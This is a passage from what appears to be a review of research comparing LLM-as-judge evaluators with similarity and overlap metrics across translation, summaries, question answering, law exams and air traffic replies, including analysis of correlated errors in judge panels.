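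Three metrics, chrF, BERTScore and COMET-22, did not change between the contests. In 2025, they ranked in that order, with similar scores. In 2026, COMET-22 came first, chrF was just behind, and BERTScore trailed both by more than 0.1. Better judges can't have caused this shift, so the test itself must have changed in a way that affects which evaluators do well.

The new statistic is a likely reason. When people prefer one translation, tie-calibrated accuracy penalizes a tie as much as a wrong choice, while PDP penalizes it much less. That is why the judge in the earlier four-passage example, which tied three passages, scored below the metric on tie-calibrated accuracy but above it on PDP. If Claude 4 did poorly in 2025 because of ties, the switch to PDP would have helped it considerably, with no change in the model.

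The choice of judge model also matters. In 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.510 on the same translations, with the same ratings and statistic. Their prompts differed, but the prompt alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. So the new test did not favour judges so strongly that any of them would win. It remains unclear whether a 2025 judge such as GPT-4.1 would have beaten chrF on it.

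The new rating method is a weaker explanation. Random error in human ratings lowers every evaluator's agreement, so removing some of it should raise all the figures without changing their order. Annotators may also judge differently when they see translations together. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, the professional human translation ranked fifth of ten by average score when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three together. But the averages were close, and the experiment used only 97 passages in one language pair.

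The references also changed. In 2025, professionals wrote them from scratch. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program-selected references were built and warns that any bias in the selection carries over to every evaluation that uses them. Ten of its language pairs had no reference that a person had helped produce. This might have hurt BERTScore, but chrF used the same references and still did fairly well.

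The 2025 ratings are public, so anyone could recalculate that year's segment-level results with PDP to isolate the effect of the statistic. Running GPT-4.1 on the 2026 translations would show how much of the judges' lead comes from newer models. For now, the change of statistic and the stronger judges probably both contributed, in unknown proportions.

### Finding the errors

An evaluator can rank systems well but be poor at identifying what is wrong with a translation. In 2025, WMT also asked entrants to mark the exact location and severity of each error. The organisers used F1 to compare these marks with one annotator's, character by character, and scored a second annotator the same way in 14 of the language pairs.

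The best automatic entry, a version of Gemma 3 trained further on earlier MQM ratings, averaged 13.5 out of 100. The second annotator's results for the individual language pairs average 40.0, although the paper gives the average as 47.5.

Even the second annotator's average of 40.0 overstates how consistent people usually were. In Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, many translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script, and in Maasai many were hallucinated text. Annotators often marked these passages as one long error, which is easy to agree on. Without those four languages, the second annotator's average falls to 27, and the best automatic entry's is 11. On English to Japanese, the second annotator scored 12.0 and an entry built on o3 and o4-mini scored 10.1. People were still better than the automatic entries at finding errors, but on ordinary translations they often disagreed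 about where the errors were.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found a similar gap with four other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. They used a looser rule, counting two marks as a match if they shared at least one character. On the 2025 ESA ratings, F1 was 0.45 between two people and 0.30 or 0.31 between each model and a person.

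Models had the most trouble with minor errors. On MQM ratings from 2023, the best models scored nearly as high as people on major errors (0.43 against 0.45) but only about half as high on minor ones (0.17 against 0.33). This gap matters more as translation systems improve, because the best systems increasingly differ mainly in minor errors.

At least 80% of the character positions the models gave did not match the words they had quoted as wrong, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead. It is probably better to have an error-listing judge quote the wrong words and use a program to find their position.

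These results are less favourable to judges than those of Popov and colleagues, who used newer models and tuned their prompts on one language pair. Those prompts did worse on some other languages, so the findings are compatible.

### Language variants and low-resource languages

Almaghout and colleagues also compared overall ESA scores. They replaced one annotator with a model and checked whether agreement went up or down. The 2025 data covered 44 combinations of language pair and type of text. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the annotators significantly better than the annotators agreed with each other in 8 combinations and significantly worse in 20. For GPT-OSS-120B, the counts were 3 and 32.

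The models' worst failure was in scoring translations from English to Egyptian Arabic. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that about 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. Annotators gave them zero, as the guidelines required, and agreed with one another almost perfectly. The models had the same instruction but gave most of them high scores because the meaning was right, and their agreement with the annotators was negative.

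Lavie and colleagues' results fit this. They checked how well each evaluator could pick out translations that people had scored below 10. For Egyptian Arabic, the second annotator had an F1 of 98%, GPT-4.1 and BERTScore both had 84%, and Claude 4 had 77%. Low-scoring translations were so common that flagging every translation would have given an F1 of about 76%. BERTScore may have matched GPT-4.1 because it had a reference in the right variety, and a translation in the wrong variety uses different words.

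In English-to-Serbian translation, where some systems wrote in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, the judges did much better. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Claude 4 scored 73%, compared with 86% for the second annotator and 50% for BERTScore.

For languages with little written material, the human ratings can be as doubtful as the judge's. In an unpublished set of 70 language pairs, Almaghout and colleagues found that when neither language was English, three of the four models agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators' agreement was unusually low on those pairs, so it was easy to exceed. On English to Thai and English to Hindi, two rounds of human ratings were practically unrelated, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one round far more than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using a model this way to find rounds of ratings that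 need checking.

Some languages have no human ratings for testing a judge in advance. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a judge built on GPT-5.4 that the pair entered in the 2026 contest, which included Northern Sámi. Neither of them speaks the language and they had no rated translations, so they damaged half of 2,000 existing passages with missing words, stray words and wrong punctuation, and checked whether the judge could tell the damaged passages from the intact ones. Real translation errors are much subtler. Northern Sámi is in one of the eight language pairs behind the 2026 averages above, so a judge could lead that table and still be unreliable in Northern Sámi.

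### A judge and ten annotators

The *Hy-MT3* report also compares TransRubric with its ten professional annotators, who all scored three translations of each of 217 Chinese or English texts. For each of the 651 pairs of translations, Tencent checked whether each annotator and TransRubric ranked the two translations in the same order as the gold standard, which is the average of the annotators' scores after experts revised them.

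TransRubric did so in 59.9% of pairs, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best reached 61.3%. TransRubric was nine pairs behind the best annotator and one behind the third-best, so its exact rank among the top four means little. For this test it ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, not on the Gemini model that performed so well on the WMT ratings.

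A standard built on the annotators' own scores should favour the annotators. That makes the judge's result more impressive, though it is hard to say by how much. An annotator who had helped to set the standard should agree with it well over half the time, but 54.7% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Either the ten people disagreed so much that their average was a poor match for any one person's scores, or the experts changed many of the scores. If the experts changed most of them, the annotators' advantage was small.

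Tencent also says its judge is far more consistent than people, but it compares variation between runs of one judge with disagreement among ten people. Ten runs of TransRubric on the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 points among the ten annotators. For a fair test, Tencent would have to ask the same annotator to score each translation several times. Consistency also wouldn't make the judge accurate, since a judge that overrated Modern Standard Arabic by the same amount on every run would be perfectly consistent.

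## Summaries, answers, dialogue and exam scripts

Outside translation, no yearly contest supplies a shared set of human ratings, so the evidence comes from separate studies with different judges, metrics and statistics. Four of the studies below use 200 rated texts or fewer, and in two of those only one person rated each text. Model judges match human ratings better than the metrics in most of the comparisons, by margins that range from very small to wide. On German law exams, metrics that count shared words did about as well as the model judges.

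### News summaries

Much of the early evidence for model judges came from SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems generated from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on the four criteria that G-Eval later used. On this set, G-Eval's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.514, compared with 0.225 for BERTScore.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested two newer open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 (27 billion parameters each), as judges of the same summaries. They rounded G-Eval's weighted scores to whole numbers and compared them with the median expert rating on 320 summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency, it was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5.

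Alpha can be negative because one rater is consistently stricter than another, so a negative value doesn't have to mean that the judges preferred clumsy summaries. Suppose the experts gave every summary a 5 and the judge gave every summary a 3. They would differ on every summary, while two scores drawn at random from the whole set would differ only half the time, so alpha would be about −1. Something similar may have happened here. The experts gave most summaries high marks for fluency, but a judge that followed the rubric would have marked them all down, because the rubric required text without formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case. The crowdworkers also disagreed with the experts about fluency, with an alpha of −0.39.

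The researchers then looked for information about quality inside the judges. They took the embedding that a late layer computes at the last position before the judge gives its score. They converted it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each criterion they kept the features that were active disproportionately often on either the summaries experts had rated high or those they had rated low, which left between 42 and 87 features. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple regression that predicts the expert rating from those features, on the other 1,280 summaries.

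| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better than the judges' own scores in seven of eight cases, though the gains on relevance are within the margin of error. The comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on 1,280 expert ratings and the judges were given none. Haldar and colleagues therefore fitted the judges' scores to the same ratings. This helped, as expected if the judges' strictness was part of the problem, but the fitted scores still did worse than the probes. Simple statistics of the summary text predicted fluency far less well than the probes did, with an alpha of at most 0.14. The models therefore seem to compute something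 about quality that their scores leave out.

That something is harder to identify. Automatic descriptions of Gemma 3's features refer to numbers and code, but to nothing that resembles a criterion for summaries. The sparse autoencoder wasn't essential, since probes trained on the original list of numbers did nearly as well. The training and test summaries also share articles and systems, which could help a probe.

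To use such a probe, a developer needs an open model and rated summaries. The result is in effect a trained metric that uses a judge's internal numbers instead of BERT's embeddings.

### Answers to factual questions

Model judges outperform similarity metrics most clearly on short factual answers. For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to write questions about facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but little known elsewhere. Some questions are about a photograph. Two annotators marked each model's answer right or wrong and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.84. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and also marked the model's answer right or wrong.

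On individual answers, the judge's verdicts correlated with the annotators' at 0.79 on text questions and 0.81 on picture questions. The best overlap metric, chrF, reached 0.59 and 0.41, and BLEURT reached 0.55 and 0.45. Part of the gap may arise because the judge used the same two labels as the annotators, while chrF gives a continuous score. A continuous score can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no label, even if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, especially on the picture questions.

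The judge and the annotators agreed on about 90% of the text answers, and the judge wrongly passed about as many answers as it wrongly failed. But it tended to misgrade the same questions whichever model had answered them, so testing more models would not average out these errors. The misgraded questions included some about the singer Karel Gott and the football club Baník Ostrava.

Libovický and colleagues report BERTScore only at system level. On text questions, its average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.95 for the judge, 0.87 for chrF, 0.83 for ROUGE and 0.73 for BLEU. They ranked only a handful of models, so swapping two adjacent models in a ranking changes its correlation by 0.1 or more, and BERTScore's deficit of 0.05 against chrF is small by comparison. The deficit is still plausible, because most of the answers are short phrases built around a name,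 and a wrong name can have an embedding close to the right one's but usually shares few characters with it.

The same Llama model lost to chrF in the 2026 translation contest, where it had to judge small differences in quality without a reference. Here it only had to check an answer against a trusted one.

The result was much weaker for longer answers. In *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (Junqueira and Moreira, 2026), four chatbots answered 50 Portuguese questions about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change, using a passage supplied with each question. Three native speakers rated each of the 200 answers from 1 to 5. The judge, GPT-4o, saw the passage but not the reference answer.

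| Rank correlation with people | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| METEOR | 0.04 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

The judge does best, but only its correlation for completeness is of much use. It gave every answer a 5 for clarity, so no correlation can be calculated there. Junqueira and Moreira conclude that the metrics are inadequate, but this test would have been hard for any evaluator. The chatbots' average ratings for correctness were between 4.46 and 4.74, which leaves little variation to predict, and the raters often disagreed (kappa between 0.13 and 0.50). The results show that the evaluators couldn't tell good answers from slightly better ones, but not whether they would catch bad ones.

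In one bad answer, a chatbot said the text did not specify where a certain well was located, although the reference gives the town of Mossoró in Brazil. People marked the answer down, but the judge, which did not have the reference, gave it full marks. BERTScore, which compares answers with the reference, gave it 0.59. The researchers count this as another failure because the score looks respectable, but the four chatbots' average BERTScores were between 0.78 and 0.81, so this answer scored well below a typical one.

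The judge did better at ranking the four chatbots. Its average completeness scores put them in the same order as people did, with the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 first. BERTScore and ROUGE-L put Sabiá-3 last. Sabiá-3 wrote more than the one short sentence the prompt had asked for. People liked the extra detail, but it lowered the metric scores because it made the answers less similar to the brief references.

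A third study, *Evaluating RAG-based QA Systems* by Miyaji, Moulin and colleagues, is weaker evidence than its main result makes it seem. It compared two systems that answer consultants' questions from a company's documents, one built on GPT-4o-mini and the other on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 questions and one expert per judgment. Prometheus 2, a language model trained further as an evaluator, agreed with the experts on the better answer 80% of the time. But the experts preferred the Gemini system in 75% of the comparisons, so a judge that always chose Gemini would have agreed with them that often. A general-purpose model with a few examples in its prompt agreed only 60% of the time.

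Prometheus 2 did worse when it scored answers one at a time. It gave the GPT system an average of 4.1 and the Gemini system 4.0, while the experts gave them 3.5 and 4.5. BLEU and BERTScore both ranked Gemini first, as the experts did. But with only two systems, a random ranking would be right half the time, and Miyaji and colleagues don't report how closely the metrics matched human ratings of individual answers.

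### Dialogue and the spread across tasks

Embeddings had one of their better results on open-ended chat requests. In 2024, Aynetdinov and Akbik compared the outputs of 12 chat models and found that SemScore, an embedding-based metric, followed human evaluation more closely than any other metric they tried. They made this comparison only at system level, and newer chat models have since superseded those of that time.

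No similarly broad comparison between metrics and judges exists for dialogue, but Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran a broad test of judges alone in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They combined 20 existing datasets with human ratings, more than 70,000 items in all, into JUDGE-BENCH and ran 11 models on it, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. Newer models have superseded all 11, so the exact figures are out of date, but the differences between tasks are too large to ignore.

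The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with people on seven of the datasets. The last column shows one rater's agreement with the raters' combined verdict, which includes that rater's own answer, so the comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o.

| What the judge rated | Statistic | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
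| Everyday human conversations (DailyDialog) | Spearman | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Chatbot replies on set topics (Topical Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chatbot replies in character (Persona Chat) | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o came fairly close to a person as a judge of everyday human conversations but fell far behind on chatbot replies. Those replies had to satisfy several criteria at once, and every model did poorly at judging one of them, how engaging a text is. People agreed with one another reasonably well about the replies, so the criteria were clear enough to use.

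The safety results are harder to interpret. Some models refused to rate sensitive material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid responses with random ones, which pulls agreement towards zero. But random responses can't explain agreement clearly below zero, so the judges must have disagreed with people systematically. People also disagreed widely with one another about which conversations were safe.

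Even within a single task, a judge's reliability depends on the difficulty of the examples. On LLMBar, where the judge decides which of two outputs follows an instruction, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 on ordinary pairs but 0.58 on pairs designed to make the worse output look attractive. The kappa of a smaller Mixtral model fell from 0.54 to 0.06.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on acceptability and verbosity, and the Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. On SummEval, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.54 for Mixtral 8x22B and 0.35 for GPT-4o. The correlations varied so little across SummEval's four criteria that the one for fluency must have been positive for both models. This supports the view that Haldar and colleagues' negative figures reflect strictness more than a reversed ranking.

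All the models in JUDGE-BENCH agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. This seems to contradict Narayanan, whose judge agreed with three experts but mostly not with five crowdworkers. But Narayanan compared the two groups on the same summaries, while experts and non-experts in JUDGE-BENCH mostly rated different datasets. The difference in JUDGE-BENCH may come from the tasks, so I give Narayanan's result more weight.

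### Exam scripts and radio calls

Legal exams are the best case for overlap metrics. For the human-graded part of *BenGER*, three reviewers gave each of 45 answers to German law cases a mark out of 100, without knowing who had written it. People wrote 15 of the answers alone and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same rubric and reference solutions as the reviewers. The table shows each evaluator's Pearson correlation with the reviewers' average mark.

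| Evaluator | 30 answers by people | 15 answers by models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini judge | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| METEOR | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| MoverScore | 0.87 (7 answers) | 0.85 |
| BERTScore | not available | 0.59 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.53 (7 answers) | −0.01 |

The judge's scores correlate slightly better with human grades than the overlap metrics do on answers written by people, but all three overlap metrics and MoverScore correlate better than the judge on answers written by models. The samples are too small to establish which is better. With 15 answers, a measured correlation of 0.64 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.9. *BenGER* also includes nearly 7,000 answers to published exams, but people did not grade them. The correlations for those answers compare the metrics with the judge, so they don't show which is closer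 to human grades.

Overlap works here because German exam answers follow a fixed scheme. The writer states the legal rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion, citing particular statutes. A good answer therefore shares many words with the reference solution. Length explains part of the correlations, which weakened but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for it.

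Compared with the reviewers, the judge gave lower marks to answers that overlapped heavily with the reference, relative to other answers. This suggests that the judge doesn't simply reward closeness to the reference. It also fits the earlier suspicion that the reviewers gave some credit for matching the reference's wording.

The judge also did worse on answers by models when the researchers tested whether it could replace a reviewer. It passed for three of the five reviewers on answers by people and for none on answers by models. In JUDGE-BENCH, every judge likewise agreed better with human raters on human-written text, but the human and machine texts mostly came from different tasks, whereas here people and models answered the same exam questions.

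Judges also differ in how high they mark, which correlation does not measure. On the 15 answers written by models, GPT-5.4-mini's marks were on average within a point of the reviewers', while Gemini 3.1 Pro's were 18 points higher and Qwen3.5-397B's were 17 points higher. On a larger set of model answers, with a pass mark of 50, GPT-5.4-mini passed 62% and Qwen3.5-397B passed 88% of the same answers.

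Air traffic control also uses fixed phrases, but there the AI judge still matched human ratings better than semantic similarity did. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the role of controller on a recorded flight around San Francisco Bay. An expert rated 180 of the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared those ratings with a GPT-5.5 judge's scores and with each reply's similarity to what the real controller had said.

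| Evaluator | Individual replies | Ranking of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| TF-IDF (shared words, with rare words counting more) | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| BLEU-1 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

These are rank correlations, and the judge's 0.67 is probably too high. The expert could see the judge's scores while filling in the form. The researchers chose the 180 replies to include ones that the judge had rated good, middling and bad, which tends to raise the judge's correlation. They drew these from the replies most similar to the real controller's, which narrows the range of the similarity scores and tends to lower the metrics' correlations. The judge's lead may well survive a fairer test, but I expect it to shrink.

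The near-zero figure for sentence embeddings is easier to believe. Every reply is a short instruction to the same aircraft, so the replies all have similar embeddings, even though a safe reply often differs from a dangerous one by only a number or a verb. One model told an aircraft in flight to taxi. The expert gave that reply a 2, and its embedding similarity to the real reply was 0.56. A reply that the expert gave a 5 had a similarity of only 0.63. ROUGE-L gave both replies 0.39, and the judge gave both a 1.

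The judge was generally harsher than the expert. On replies that it scored 1 or 2, the expert's ratings were 1.4 points higher on average. Ghazanfari and colleagues say that erring in this direction is safer for screening, which is reasonable, though it could burden a controller who had to review every false alarm.

### What decides which evaluator wins

The table compares the judges with the best similarity metric and the best overlap metric for which each study reports a segment-level figure. A dash means the study reports no such figure.

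| Texts | Rated texts; raters for each | Model judge | Semantic-similarity metric | Overlap metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (G-Eval, 2023) | 1,600; 3 experts | 0.51 | BERTScore 0.23 | ROUGE-2 0.21 |
| Short answers, text (Libovický and colleagues) | Answers to 1,408 questions; 2 | 0.79 | – | chrF 0.59 |
| Short answers, pictures (Libovický and colleagues) | Answers to 548 questions; 2 | 0.81 | – | chrF 0.41 |
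| One-sentence answers, completeness (Junqueira and Moreira) | 200; 3 | 0.38 | BERTScore −0.06 | METEOR 0.11 |
| Law exams by people (*BenGER*) | 30; 3 | 0.76 | MoverScore 0.87 (7 answers) | METEOR 0.71 |
| Law exams by models (*BenGER*) | 15; 3 | 0.64 | MoverScore 0.85 | METEOR 0.78 |
| Radio calls (Ghazanfari and colleagues) | 180; 1 | 0.67 | Sentence embeddings 0.09 | TF-IDF 0.38 |

The figures are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the statistics and the range of quality differ.

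Overlap metrics come closest to the language-model judge when a good text has to contain particular words, such as a place name or a statute number, and fall behind when the same point can be worded in many ways, as in a news summary. Whole-text embeddings do worst when all the outputs share a subject and a style, because the embeddings then differ little. MoverScore, which compares texts piece by piece, did far better than sentence embeddings on the law exams, although both are semantic-similarity metrics.

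How much better a language-model judge does than similarity metrics depends heavily on what it can check. Even an older open model such as Llama 3.3 70B graded reliably when it had a reference and a definite question, whereas GPT-4o without a reference gave full marks to a chatbot that had missed the answer. Judges also match human ratings better on correctness and factual consistency than on how engaging or safe a reply is, where agreement has been low and has varied between datasets.

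The choice between a judge and a metric matters less to a developer who only wants to rank systems. ROUGE-L ranked the nine air traffic models almost as well as the judge, and chrF was not far behind the judge in ranking models on regional questions. This works only when the systems write in a similar way. In the Portuguese study, the chatbot that people liked best wrote the longest answers, and both BERTScore and ROUGE-L ranked it last.

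## Where model judges agree with one another more than with people

A model judge can match human ratings better than a similarity metric does and still judge quality poorly, because on some tasks the metric's scores are almost unrelated to people's. For example, GPT-4o beat BERTScore on the Portuguese questions about the ocean, but it did not reliably pick the more correct answer.

Developers without human ratings often use several model judges instead, and trust the scores if the judges agree. But judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged feedback on 366 buggy Python programs from high schools. They accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

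Two judges can agree often and be accurate overall while missing most of the wrong outputs. Suppose that 90% of outputs are right, and that each judge accepts 96% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. Even if their errors are independent, the judges agree on 89% of outputs, and each is correct on 89%.

In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed more closely with a second judge, GPT-5.4, than with people. The two models' rankings of the agents' work had a correlation of 0.92 on text and 0.87 on visual material. When people scored 24 items of each kind, Sonnet's correlation with them was 0.79 on text but −0.26 on visual material. Twenty-four items are too few to prove that Sonnet ranks visual work backwards, but the close agreement between the two judges didn't reveal Sonnet's poor match with people's scores.

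### Five judges and three raters

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied this pattern in Indian languages with 42 judges. Fifteen were general-purpose models, and the other 27 were variants that the researchers had fine-tuned, recalibrated or given rated examples. The judges scored two sets of chatbot answers:

- **Cultural questions.** These cover health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Three people each rated the same 1,182 answers, and five models judged them: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.
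- **Community health.** These are answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Fourteen of the general-purpose models and all the variants judged them.

Only the cultural questions have separate ratings from each person, so the study's main result comes from five judges, not 42. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people.

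| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

Mukherjee and colleagues treat task quality as checkable because it concerns whether an answer meets the task's verifiable requirements. On the other two criteria, which they call subjective, the model judges agreed with each other about as closely as people agreed with each other, but the models agreed much less closely with people.

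Random error alone can't explain the gap. If judges and people rated the same quality and differed only through independent errors, then by the attenuation formula, the judge–person correlation would be the square root of the product of the judge–judge and person–person correlations. That would be about 0.36 on each subjective criterion and 0.50 on task quality. The measured correlations are lower in all three cases, so the judges share preferences or mistakes that people don't, even on task quality.

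In the health examples the researchers selected, the model judges rewarded medically complete answers, while people gave more weight to whether patients could afford the treatment and whether the answer was emotionally reassuring.

Whether an answer contains invented facts is a factual matter, so it is questionable to call hallucination a subjective criterion. But the judges had no reference and were prompted to rely on general knowledge, so the contrast may depend partly on what they could check. Task quality is also the only checkable criterion in the study, so the 88% might not apply to other checkable criteria.

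The gap also varies by language. The correlation between two judges exceeded the correlation between a judge and a person by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu.

Agreement with people looks far worse on community health. The average correlation was 0.18 between judges and 0.09 between a judge and people. When the judges chose the better of two answers, kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. But the published labels pool 15 annotators and don't record who gave which rating, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed with one another. If their ratings were mostly noise, even a perfect judge would have had a low correlation with them.

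### Averaged raters and the angle

Mukherjee and colleagues found that a judge's ratings of task quality had an average correlation of 0.418 with one person's ratings, below the 0.474 between two people. When they compared the same judges with the average of all three raters, the correlation rose to 0.519. This is higher than the correlation between two people only because an averaged rating is easier to match than one person's.

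The Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three such raters a reliability of 0.73. That predicts a rise from 0.418 to 0.519, which is exactly what the researchers found. To make the comparison fair, they held out one rater at a time and measured both that rater and the judges against the average of the other two.

The study reports its results as angles between sets of scores. We can treat each set, after subtracting its average, as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the Pearson correlation, so $\cos\theta = r$. The study ignores the sign of $r$, so its angles run from 0° (perfect correlation) to 90° (no correlation). The table converts the published average angles back into correlations.

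| Criterion | Judge: angle | Judge: correlation | Held-out person: angle | Held-out person: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 0.49 | 56.4° | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 0.25 | 64.4° | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 0.29 | 63.8° | 0.44 |

Dividing the judge's correlation by the person's gives roughly 88%, 58% and 66% again, so for a single criterion the angle adds no information beyond the correlation. The angle can also make a gap look smaller than it is. On linguistic acceptability, correlations of 0.43 and 0.25 are only 11 degrees apart.

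The best single judge slightly outperformed the held-out person on task quality, at 55.3°. No judge did so on the other two criteria.

### What training changed

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to bring three open models (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse) closer to people on the community-health answers by fine-tuning them on human ratings and preferences. The models' scores varied only about a third as much as people's before fine-tuning, and 1.08 times as much afterward.

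The correlation with people's ratings rose much less, from 0.08 to 0.13. Stretching a set of scores doesn't affect its correlation with another set, so training had mostly changed how much of the scale the judges used, not which answers they preferred. On completeness, the correlation fell from 0.134 to 0.079.

A trained version of Sarvam-M with human-rated examples in its prompt did best, reaching 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5 without such help. Rescaling a trained judge's scores to match human ratings did not reproduce the gain, so the examples probably did more than correct the judge's scale. But 0.184 is still low, and the researchers tried this combination on only one model.

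### Why a panel stops improving

Adding more judges is the other obvious remedy. Averaging reduces error because one judge's mistakes partly cancel another's. Suppose each of $k$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The error variance of their average is:

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left(k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2\right) = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

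As $k$ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the variance tends to $r\sigma^2$. With $r = 0.6$, a panel of five judges has an error variance of $(0.6 + 0.4/5)\sigma^2 = 0.68\sigma^2$, which is 32% lower than a single judge's. Five judges with independent errors would lower it by 80%. Even a thousand judges with $r = 0.6$ would leave about 60% of a single judge's error variance.

Here $r$ is the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their scores. Two excellent judges have highly correlated scores because both track quality. Measuring their errors requires human ratings or another standard.

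The formula also covers only errors that vary from one output to the next. If every judge scores 15 points too high, the average is also 15 points too high. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that majority voting helped only marginally when every judge was too lenient. It proposes letting a minority of judges veto an output, which should catch more wrong outputs but would also reject more right ones.

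Mukherjee and colleagues measured the effect of averaging on the cultural questions. The first three columns below show their angles converted into correlations with the average of two raters. The last column shows the estimated correlation between a very large panel of people and that same average, based on the correlation between two people.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | One person | Very many people |
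|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Two judges were enough to beat one person on task quality, but five judges only came close to one person on the other criteria. The researchers conclude that no panel of these judges, however large, would match one person on those criteria.

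That conclusion is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the improvement from each extra judge keeps shrinking by the same factor, about 0.6. In their data, the improvements shrink more slowly as the panel grows, as the variance formula predicts. Fitting that formula to their results suggests that a very large panel of models would roughly match one person on linguistic acceptability and slightly beat one person on hallucinations. But it would still be far behind a large panel of people, because adding judges can't cancel an error they share.

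Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. On the community-health answers, the judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. The closest pair was Qwen3-Next and GPT-4o.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in a panel of nine leading models from seven families. The judges decided whether one statement follows from another, on three datasets with 100 human labels per item. Together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges had the same correlation $r$, a panel of $k$ judges would be equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)r)$ independent ones, so nine judges equivalent to two would imply an $r$ of about 0.44. Established methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and an ideal one with independent errors,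 even when they had access to the correct answers.

### Discounting judges that vote together

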